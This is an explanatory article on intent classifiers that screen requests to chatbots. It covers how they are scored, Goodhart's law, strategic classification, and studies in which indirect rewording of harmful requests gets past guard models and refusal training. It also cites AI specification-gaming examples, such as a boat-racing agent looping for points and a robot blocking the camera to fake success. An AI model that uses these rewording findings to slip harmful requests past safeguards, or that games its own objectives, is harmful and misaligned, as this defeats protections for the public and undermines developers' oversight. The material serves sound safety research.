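# Proxy gaming and over-optimisation in classifiers that judge user intent

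## What an intent classifier does and how it is scored

An intent classifier is a model, or a component of one, that estimates from a request whether the user is seeking something harmful. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these classifiers to keep people from getting help with weapons, computer break-ins or fraud. A classifier cannot observe intent directly, so it relies on a proxy, which is a measurable substitute. The proxy is the wording of the request, sometimes combined with the earlier conversation or the account's history. People can reword a harmful request without changing their aims, and developers can tune a system to score better on the proxy without improving protection. This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

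### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to scan a company's network for exposed machines. Before or while the target model (the model that answers users) replies, a classifier processes the text and produces a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold in advance. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest form of the rule for Google's classifiers, which is to flag a request if its score exceeds the threshold τ and otherwise let it through. This rule treats a request that scores just above τ the same as one that scores 0.99.

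Systems handle flagged requests in different ways. The crudest is to refuse. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for users of its Claude Fable models, describes a gentler approach. Classifiers run on every request, and if one flags a biology question, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. Requests for offensive hacking techniques go to the older Opus 4.8. No model answers attempts to extract a Fable model's reasoning. The classifiers check everything the model takes in, including files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger a block.

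The remaining possibility is escalation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, describes a process with several stages. A fast classifier first checks only whether the conversation touches on biology and chemistry, or on cybersecurity. If it does, a second, slower model places the generated response in a written taxonomy of threats and blocks high-risk responses. In some higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers can pause the reply partway through while a separate check runs. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may face deeper automated review and sometimes review by a person. OpenAI's help page for its GPT-5.6 models also says that a high volume of risky-looking requests can bring extra checks on everything the account sends for a while, whatever the topic.

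Escalation also lets a system use two thresholds instead of a simple filter's one. Kramár and colleagues used a classifier that needs little compute to decide requests with very low or very high scores, and sent only the uncertain ones in between to a large language model. When the large model handled about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide.

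### Intent, request and output

The user's intent, the wording of the request and the harm the answer could do are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. The wording and the correct answer are the same whether that person is preparing a holiday display, doing a school project or building a bomb.

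The same intent can lead to different requests. Someone building a bomb can ask about bombs or about fireworks. Harmful intent can also end in a harmless output, because the target model may refuse or get the chemistry wrong. So the intent, the request and the output do not determine one another. An intent classifier infers the intent from the request, before the output exists.

How much an intent classifier has to infer about the user depends on the subject. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) sort cybersecurity tasks for the AI company Reflection AI in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They treat writing a patch as always harmless and deploying a worm as always harmful. Penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses, counts as harmful only when the purpose is malicious. The classifier therefore has to infer the user's purpose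 for penetration testing, but can judge patches and worms by topic alone.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users with blocked requests that "changing the wording does not change whether a request is allowed." This is right as policy, since the rule concerns what the user is asking for. But a classifier computes its score from the wording, so the score can change even when the user is still asking for the same thing. Most of the trouble with intent classifiers comes from this mismatch.

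### The main kinds

The most common kind is the guard model, a separate language model that developers train on labelled examples to mark requests or answers safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are widely used open ones. Most guard models write out their verdict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which takes a lot of computation for a yes-or-no answer. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard that processes the whole text and scores every label in a single pass. It has 0.3 billion parameters, while its rivals have 7 to 27 billion. Its average accuracy score on harmful requests was within 1.7 points of the best, and it had up to 16 times the throughput.

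Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an influential way to produce training examples for a guard. Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution" of allowed and disallowed content (recipes for mustard are allowed, but not for mustard gas), had Claude generate large numbers of requests and answers for each class, and trained classifiers on the result. Anthropic was still using this method in August 2026, when it narrowed Claude Fable 5's biology classifier. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier.

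Other models skip that step and reason over a written policy when they make each judgement. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is the standard example, and the second-stage monitor for GPT-6 Astra is a similar model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gave gpt-oss-safeguard a short policy that separates a request for help with harm from a "benign mention" of a sensitive topic in education, news, fiction or defence. An operator who wants to draw that line elsewhere can edit the policy without changing the model.

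An activation probe is a small classifier that doesn't need a separate language model. It takes as input the target model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. Because the target model has already done most of the computation, the probe adds very little. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The newest example is the Iris Cyber Probe of Alfano and colleagues, which rescores the conversation at every token. With alarms limited to 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used a full language model to read the text. The probe slowed the system's output by 0.6% when it ran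 on one additional processor.

Refusal training teaches the target model itself to answer or refuse according to the apparent intent of the prompt, without adding a separate component. OpenAI's o3 was trained this way. Given a detailed version of the fireworks question, it treated the request as benign and answered in full. OpenAI has since shifted its training towards the safety of the answer, but refusal remains a layer of its defences. In tests without other safeguards, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe handling of severe biology requests and 0.970 for dual-use ones, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.943 and 0.911. The score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.989 for Sol to 0.978 for Astra. Refusal training therefore involves the same trade-off between handling harmful requests safely and answering harmless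 ones, even though the operator has no visible threshold to move.

### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Recall and the false positive rate describe that trade-off. Recall is the share of harmful requests that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never lowers one, and raising the threshold does the reverse. Recall means very little without the false positive rate, because a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

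For this reason, researchers usually fix the false positive rate first. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) ran each classifier on 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Karne set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of these prompts, then measured recall on harmful requests at that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers on WildChat at a stricter 0.1%. Figures from different papers are hard to compare unless both the false positive rate and the harmless material match, since a threshold that flags 5% of tricky but harmless security work may flag a far smaller share of ordinary traffic.

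The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures a classifier's performance without choosing a single threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold is loosened. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5.

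AUROC is a fair measure of how well a classifier ranks requests, but a poor guide to how it will perform in deployment. A classifier that scores every harmful request above 99.9% of harmless ones but below the remaining 0.1% has an AUROC of 0.999, yet it catches no harmful requests at any false positive rate under 0.1%.

Two classifiers can also have similar F1 scores but catch very different shares of harmful requests when false alarms are limited. F1 is a popular single score that combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct). *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares a new guard model with several general-purpose ones. On harmful requests, the guard model's F1 was 88.8% and a DeepSeek model's was 88.5%. With each threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, the guard model caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and the DeepSeek model caught 46.6%.

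### Why the false positive rate has to be so low

Harmful requests are rare, so even a good classifier can make more false flags than correct ones. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a classifier with 90% recall correctly flags 90 of them, but it can also wrongly flag any of the 999,900 harmless requests.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
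|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |

When harmful requests are rare enough, more than 99 in 100 of the requests flagged by a classifier with a 1% error rate are harmless. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless requests, the same classifier would have a precision of about 99%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, therefore warns against estimating precision from balanced sets. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example from fraud detection, in which precision varies more than tenfold as the assumed frequency of attacks changes, while AUROC stays the same.

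Every row of the table uses 90% recall, which is optimistic. With a real classifier, a stricter threshold lowers recall, so a developer who wants the bottom row's figures without that loss needs a better classifier.

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, which Cunningham and colleagues write limited how widely the company could deploy them. Their replacement flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is 500 flags per million requests, compared with 3,800 at a rate of 0.38%. A flag rate includes correct flags, but when harm is this rare it nearly equals the false positive rate. The reduction came partly from using a probe to send about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 requests per million, to a larger classifier that judged each request together with its answer. A false alarm from the probe therefore used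 some extra computation but did not turn a user away.

Biology was a large exception when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. The company blocked almost all biology queries, including many it considered very likely benign, because it feared that misuse could be catastrophic. The August 2026 update then cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. A classifier like this can have a low false positive rate across all traffic but one close to 100% among biologists. Which figure matters depends on who is asking, and a single published rate can hide the difference.

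### Why developers judge requests at all

At the same 5% limit, Iris Content Guard caught 93.2% of harmful responses, compared with 78.6% of harmful requests. Responses may therefore be easier to judge, which raises the question of why a system should judge requests at all.

Blocking a request early also saves the cost of running the main model, as Artificial Analysis points out. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a second model of comparable ability could double the bill. A small guard or a probe on the prompt adds little to the cost.

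A classifier can check the request before the target model has produced anything, or while the model is responding, so the user hardly notices a delay. Checking the answer may force the system to hold text back until the classifier reaches a verdict. Timing matters more when the model is an agent that runs commands, because it may already have carried out a break-in by the time there is a finished answer to check.

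The last reason is that an authorised tester and an intruder may need the same network scan, and the resulting reports would look alike. A safeguard that judged only the report would have to serve both or refuse both. Their requests sometimes differ, as when one user describes a contract and a test server while the other names a company and asks how to avoid its security staff. But this works only when users state their purpose honestly. When Anthropic explained why it had blocked so much of biology, it wrote that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

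## Why a score stops tracking intent once people aim at it

### Goodhart's original observation

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the law now named after him at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies his paper *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first to mention it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote the original form: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes."

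Goodhart had central banks in mind when he formulated his law. In the early 1970s they set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each bank chose whichever measure of money had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and incomes had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He also gives the usual explanation, that a new form of control gives people a reason to change their behaviour. The better-known wording, about measures that become targets, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

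An intent classifier relies on the fact that people with harmful aims tend to word their requests differently from everyone else. A fraudster has no reason to choose words carefully while a chatbot answers everything, but gains one when the chatbot starts refusing requests because of their wording.

### Four ways the relationship can break

Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In their basic set-up, which also describes a filter, a regulator cannot observe the goal G, so it measures a proxy M and permits everything with M at or above a threshold c. Here G is how innocent a request is and M is how innocent it looks. M is high when a classifier's harm score is low, and the system answers when M reaches c.

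In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting high scores also selects noise that happens to raise them. A burglar who isn't trying to fool the classifier may still look harmless because he happens to ask a short, polite question about locks. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to counter, because Bayesian reasoning can discount a high score by the amount that is probably due to noise.

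*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online post, argues that an imperfect measure is not in itself an example of Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but seven-foot players are still better on average than shorter ones, so height has not become a worse measure. The objection seems right for intent classifiers, because recall and the false positive rate already count accidental errors, and those errors don't mean that the score has become a worse measure of intent.

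*Extremal* Goodhart arises when selection favours unusual cases, where the score no longer tracks what it is meant to measure in the same way. Sometimes the fitted relationship was too simple and only worked within the range of the collected data. Sometimes the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design speed. A guard model trained mostly on everyday chat could go wrong in either way on long technical documents or in a language rare in its training data.

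*Causal* Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention. Suppose an operator notices that professionals usually explain why they need something, and that requests with explanations are mostly harmless. The operator adds a box asking every user to state a purpose. Everyone now fills in the box, so an explanation no longer helps identify harmless requests, and users' aims haven't changed. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of mistake to a teacher changing students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning.

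*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly apocryphal story about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of it, an agent has its own goal, and the regulator's incentive adds the metric M to that goal. The agent then looks for and changes something that influences M but that the regulator had ignored, perhaps because it hardly varied in the original data.

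This fits refusals closely. A user who wanted an answer now also wants to look innocent, because the operator has made the answer depend on it. Explicitness (how directly a request states its aim) is an obvious thing to change. People with harmful aims had little reason to vary it until blunt requests were refused.

Adversarial Goodhart is probably not a separate mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant write that other agents can cause any of the earlier effects, and Manheim, replying to the post quoted above, describes failures among several agents as single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. An attacker can alter a request so that it falls outside what the classifier learned, or change M directly. But an attacker looks for failures on purpose, so a low rate of accidental failure is no longer very reassuring.

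### Looking innocent and being innocent

A simple model makes this more precise. Let M = G + ξ, where M is a request's apparent innocence, G is its real innocence, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. In the model, G and ξ are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any request with G below 0 counts as harmful. This makes half of all requests harmful, far more than in real traffic, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

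For a request with M = m, the goal and the error sum to m and have the same distribution, so the expected value of each is m/2. If their variances differ, the expected value of G is m · Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

| Apparent innocence M | Expected real innocence G | Chance that the request is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 24% |
| 2 | 1 | 8% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2% |

The score overstates G by a factor of two, but a higher score always indicates a higher expected G, so selection still helps. Selection does weaken the correlation between M and G among the requests that survive it. The correlation is 0.71 across all requests but only about 0.30 among the 1% that look most innocent, because these requests have similar scores and the remaining differences are mostly noise. Yet their average G is about 1.9, compared with 0 for all requests.

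El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when errors are normally distributed, this correlation falls to zero extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. They consider this a very weak form of Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because the goal keeps improving even as the proxy becomes less informative about it.

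### When the error has a heavier tail

Normal distributions have light tails, so very large values are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the result differs when large errors are more common than large values of G. In one of their cases, G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, so the probability of an error larger than x falls only as a power of x. As the threshold rises, the expected G first increases, then drops sharply and returns to 1/2, its average without selection.

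At a very high threshold, almost all of M must come from the error, because G can contribute at most 1. With the power law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot (exponent 3.5), a request with G = 1 is about 30% more likely to reach M = 10 than one with G = 0. It is only 2.5% more likely to reach M = 100, so real innocence hardly affects which requests get through at that threshold.

An exponential error is a middle case in which the expected G rises to a plateau, because each further increase in the threshold screens out the same proportion of requests at every level of G. If G has a heavier tail than the error, the problem disappears, since a very high M then usually comes from a very high G.

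These cases assume that G and the error are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and sort the possible outcomes by what happens to the requests with the highest M.

| Outcome | What happens as selection on M becomes stricter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M and G stay correlated, and G approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
| Benign | The correlation fades, but G still approaches its maximum | Goal and error both normal |
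| Weak | Expected G stays below its maximum | Bounded goal, independent power-law error |
| Strong | Expected G falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when G is small |

The two papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called the power-law case strong because the correlation between the measure M and the goal G turns negative along the way. Under the later paper's definitions, the same case is weak because the expected G returns to its average instead of falling to its minimum.

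In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong outcome, the expected G falls roughly as (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error, m is the threshold, and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and a threshold of 10, the expected G is about 0.01 when b is 3 and 0.0001 when b is 5. A lighter tail therefore lowers the expected G more, the reverse of what one would expect from the independent case. In an even worse example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, but its tail is thickest where G is lowest, and the expected G falls without limit.

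Assuming that G and the error are independent is a poor fit for intent classifiers, because the people with the worst aims have the most reason to disguise them. Without independence, even normal distributions can give a bad result. Let a be the variance of G, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. The expected G at M = m is then m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), with the same coefficient that Majka and El-Mhamdi derive for high thresholds. They assume that G varies more than the error, which makes the coefficient positive. But if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the error varies more than G and tends to be high when G is low. The expected G is then −m/4, so requests that look more innocent are worse on average.

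The tail results are about extreme selection. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a proxy with a 0.9 correlation to the goal can become counterproductive for anyone choosing fewer than the top 49% of candidates, and that safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. An intent filter doesn't select this narrowly, because it has to let through nearly all harmless traffic. Heavy tails are therefore a minor worry as long as users write their requests without thinking about the filter.

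### When someone chooses the error

Some users try to get past the classifier, and they choose the error that the model has so far treated as random. Such a user's purpose stays fixed, say at G = −2, and they reword the request until M is high enough, so every point M gains is error. At M = 4, the m/2 rule predicts a G of 2, but this user's G is still −2.

Raising the threshold works well against random errors, which would lift only 2.3% of the requests with G = −2 to M = 0, and about 0.003% to M = 2. But someone who deliberately words a request to raise its score can still pass a higher threshold by rewording it more.

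Ordinary monitoring could easily miss this. If one request in 10,000 comes from such a person, who stops just above the threshold, averages over all traffic barely move. A developer who compared M with G across a month of conversations would find that the m/2 rule held almost perfectly, because it would fail only for the few people the classifier was meant to stop.

However, rewording a request can make it so vague or indirect that the answer is no longer useful. How far an attacker will go depends on how much usefulness they lose by rewording, and researchers studying spam filters had a theory of this trade-off long before chatbots.

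### The games behind evasion

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, model spam filtering as a game between two players called Classifier and Adversary.

1. Classifier trains on untouched messages, as though nobody would try to fool it.
2. For each spam message that Classifier would catch, Adversary works out the cheapest set of changes that would get it through. Adversary makes the changes if they cost less than getting through is worth, and otherwise leaves the message alone.
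3. Classifier works out what Adversary will do and adjusts to catch the altered messages. Adversary can then respond, and so on.

If a spammer gains 5 when a message gets through and loses 1 when it is blocked, a disguise that gets the message past the filter is worthwhile if it reduces the gain by less than 6. But a spammer won't edit a message so heavily that it no longer sells the product. That limit protects spam filters fairly well, though it gives much less protection on dual-use subjects. A bomb-maker who asks about fireworks instead still learns the ignition energy they need, so they give up almost nothing by disguising the request.

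Dalvi and colleagues assume that innocent messages never change. Innocent messages to chatbots often do change, because harmless users also rephrase after a mistaken refusal. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues let everyone adapt. In their school admissions example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but if schools admitted children on that basis, parents could fill the attic with unread books.

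The players are Jury and Contestant. Jury knows the correct label for every input, how common each input is, and what each change would cost. It publishes a classifier that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). Contestant studies the classifier and may change the input before Jury classifies it. Contestant's payoff is the verdict minus the cost of the change, so going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, and Contestant will make a change that achieves this if it costs less than 2. Jury does well when its verdict on the changed input matches the correct label of the original.

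Suppose the school wants families who own at least 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.04. A family will spend 1.96 on 49 books, but not 2 on 50. If Jury publishes a cut-off of 100, every family with 51 books or more gets in. If it publishes 149 instead, a family with 100 books buys 49 and gets in, while a family with 99 gives up. Jury again admits exactly the families the school wants, but those with between 100 and 148 books have to buy some they have no use for. A strict intent classifier similarly burdens legitimate users by making them keep explaining themselves.

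The higher cut-off works only because books cost money. If they were free, every family could reach any cut-off, and Jury would have to accept everyone or nobody. A classifier that relies on tone has nearly the same problem, because people can change their tone with almost no effort.

It helps to rely on features that people can't change without losing something they want. Hardt and colleagues tested this on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a cost function that roughly reflected the revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature. Removing a link to malware is costly, for instance, because the link was the point of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were substantially wrong. For requests to a chatbot, the comparable feature is the information the user is asking for, because users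 can easily drop an alarming phrase but still have to ask the question to get the answer.

The mathematics is harder for language than for books. Hardt and colleagues have efficient methods for "separable" costs, where the cost of moving from x to y is one number for y minus another for x, or zero if that is negative. Under this rule, if one disguise is easier than another for some users, it can't be harder for others. Requests break the rule, because a question about fireworks is an easy disguise for someone who wants to build a bomb but a useless one for someone who wants to break into a network. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a central conjecture in computer science is false. Research has since turned to more modest targets, and *On the Computational Complexity of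 Performative Prediction* (2026) defines a local optimum for the same game, one that Jury cannot improve by small changes.

Unlike Jury, real operators also do not publish their classifiers. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) covers the case where Contestant must estimate the classifier from examples. Hardt and colleagues were already sceptical of secrecy as a defence, because details leak and outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions, which for a chatbot include every refusal.

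### Specification gaming, hackable proxies and proxy failure

AI researchers use the term *specification gaming* for satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) keep a long list of examples. In one of the best known, a program learning to play a boat-racing game went in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. In another, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put itself between the object and the camera so that it appeared to succeed. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) discusses such cases together with Goodhart's law.

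*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average rewards that a policy π (a way of behaving) earns under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′). If J₁ measures the proxy and J₂ the true reward, switching from π to π′ improves the proxy score but makes the true result worse.

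Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that all matter equally. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. The proxy is hackable because it reverses the true ranking. If the robot earns rewards for both the attic and the bedroom, no set of cleaned rooms scores higher than another while having a lower true value, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

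The definition of hackability applies to intent classifiers if sending a request counts as a one-step policy. A nurse might ask bluntly about lethal doses, while a poisoner asks the same thing more carefully. If the classifier rates the poisoner's request as more innocent, it is hackable. More generally, any classifier that flags one harmless request and passes one harmful request is hackable, and every classifier in use does both.

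Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policies under consideration include every possible random mixture of actions, two reward functions that rank policies differently are always hackable unless one of them is constant. They call a pair hackable if any change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other, no matter how hard that change is to find or how little harm it does. They acknowledge that this definition is conservative. This means we can't tell a good intent classifier from a bad one by whether it is hackable, but we can by how hard it is to disguise intent from it.

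In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) focus more on repair. They write that proxies "can be gamed by optimizers and adversaries". They class proxy gaming as an alignment problem, but much of their proposed remedy comes from adversarial robustness. Developers should look for exploitable errors in a learned objective just as they would test an image classifier against doctored pictures. They also warn robustness researchers against concentrating on changes too small to see. Malware can get past a detector without closely resembling a harmless program, and a reworded request can get past an intent classifier while sharing hardly any words with the original.

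*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* by John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) gives the broadest account, treating proxy failure as an inherent risk in any goal-oriented system. The rats are from Hanoi, where, according to AI Safety Book's *Robustness*, officials paid for rat tails, people cut off the tails, and the rat population grew. The peacock tails show that proxies can fail wherever something rewards the signal, even if no one means to exploit it. Harmless users who learn which phrases get an answer will also use those phrases more, which makes the phrases less useful to a classifier for judging intent.

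### Whether evasion is reward hacking

In the boat race, the system in training was the optimiser, and it maximised the score its designers gave it. A person who rewords a request is outside the system, and nobody asked them to satisfy the classifier. They only need M to cross the threshold once to get an answer, and have no other interest in a high M. This looks much more like a spammer getting past a filter than a program exploiting its own score.

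Formal work on Goodhart's law gives some support to that view, because it mostly leaves attackers out. Majka and El-Mhamdi write that they have considered only settings without malicious players. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an influential study of what happens when training pushes too hard on a learned reward, describes its results as unlikely to capture adversarial Goodhart, because its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, as human users can. In the over-optimisation that study covers, performance on the true goal, G, usually improves for a while before it declines, but with an attacker it never improves.

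Developers also have less control over users than over a model they are training. If they catch the model exploiting its reward, they can stop the training, label the bad examples and start again, but they can't retrain their users. They can only change what users see, how hard it is to disguise intent and what an attacker gains from disguising it, which are the quantities in Dalvi's and Hardt's games.

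The argument for treating evasion and reward hacking as one phenomenon is that both exploit the classifier's errors. Suppose a developer uses one guard model both to filter requests and to reward the target model during training, and the guard mistakenly gives some harmful text a good score. A user can find that text by rewording, and the target model can find it through training. Correcting the mistake would help against both. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues more broadly that most alignment methods depend on helper models which others can exploit. If so, work on evasion also applies to reward hacking.

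An attacker could automate the search by training a model to produce requests that a classifier passes, using the classifier's score as the reward. The attacker is still outside the system, but this is ordinary reinforcement learning against a flawed proxy.

Both arguments are sound within their limits because they are about different things. The flaw in the proxy is the same in evasion and in reward hacking, so it makes sense to share methods for finding and fixing it. But the older theory of evasion is better for predicting what users will do. It includes a user's fixed purpose, the effort of disguising it and the threshold, while the theory of over-optimised rewards doesn't naturally include the first two.

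The language of reward hacking fits developers better than users. When a company trains a classifier to score well on a benchmark, the system being trained is the optimiser and the benchmark is the proxy. Goodhart saw a related temptation among authorities who set targets. Because they want to show that they have met their targets, they may ignore manipulation of the figures that they notice and claim success.

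## How classifiers mistake blunt wording for harmful intent

Researchers have measured explicitness (how directly a request states its aim) more thoroughly than any other aspect of a request's wording. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that guard models and activation probes tend to give a blunt request a much higher harm score than an indirect request for the same thing.

### Shortcut learning

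In *shortcut learning*, a model picks up a feature that predicts the label in its training data but has little to do with what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) collects examples from across machine learning, including a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but paused the game so it could never lose. Once a model finds a predictive feature, its decisions may depend entirely on that feature, even if it is only an accident of data collection.

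Suppose 90% of the harmful examples in a guard model's training data are bluntly worded, compared with 5% of the harmless ones. A rule that flags every blunt request then has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, even though it ignores what the user is asking for. Tests on held-out examples from the same dataset give the same figures, so the developer sees nothing wrong. If only 20% of harmful requests in actual use are blunt, recall drops to 20%.

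The classifier keeps treating blunt wording as a sign of harmful intent because this shortcut causes no errors on its training data. To penalise the shortcut, the developer would need to include harmful requests in soft wording and harmless ones in blunt wording, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process.

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that guard models often rely too heavily on keywords that happen to correlate with their training labels, and do much worse when the mix of keywords shifts. Activation probes can have the same weakness. *The Illusion of Intent* reports probes whose AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed telling words, which means the probes then ranked harmful requests below harmless ones about nine times in ten or more.

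*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a keyword test may change a prompt's meaning by packing it with words typical of one class, in which case a changed verdict could be correct. Its experiment, on guards that judge answers, keeps the harmful content fixed and varies only the accompanying refusal phrase. A convincing test of explicitness must likewise change a request's wording without changing what the user is asking for.

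### Trigger words in safety datasets

Safety datasets seem to be full of blunt requests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. Phrases such as "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft" are among the most frequent in the combined text. Golchin and Wetter call these phrases triggering cues, and argue that even unskilled criminals rarely incriminate themselves like this. That is plausible, but their study did not examine what criminals actually type.

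Many of AdvBench's 520 requests are also near-copies of one another. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% had a near-copy in the dataset. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. A model that refuses one of these requests will probably refuse its near-copies too, so its score includes the same success several times.

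Golchin and Wetter then had a language model rewrite the requests without the trigger words, and gave both versions to ten models. The average share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench (with duplicates removed) and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. It rose from 3.5% to 88.1% on StrongREJECT, which they had not used when designing the rewriting.

The size of these jumps calls for some caution. The rewriting changed more than individual words, so vocabulary may not explain all of the rise. The same model, GPT-5.1, also both rewrote the requests and judged the answers. The experiment tested whether target models refused, but left out guard models, which might have caught the rewritten requests.

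### The same request at three levels of explicitness

In September 2026 Karne tested a target model and its monitors together on 647 harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and Aegis 2.0. Each request had three versions. The indirect version implied the aim, the direct version stated it plainly, and the blunt version stated it without any softening. Karne kept the original request as one version and had a language model write the other two. Of the originals, 335 were blunt, 298 were direct and only 14 were indirect, which is consistent with Golchin and Wetter's description of these datasets.

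Two language models rated the explicitness of each version in every set from 1 to 10 and judged whether a good answer to it would also satisfy the original request. Karne accepted a set only if the average rating rose by at least two points from each level to the next and both models judged that the request was unchanged. The final averages for the three levels were 3.3, 6.2 and 9.1.

Two people then reviewed 100 of the sets without seeing the labels. One judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97% of the sets, and the other in all of them. They rated the indirect version least explicit in 88% and 83% of the sets, but reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33%, usually because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect and blunt wording is therefore much more reliable than that between direct and blunt.

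The target model was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. Karne sampled eight answers to every version and counted a version as answered if at least one gave the requested help. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions (53%), 71 of the direct ones (11%) and 12 of the blunt ones (2%).

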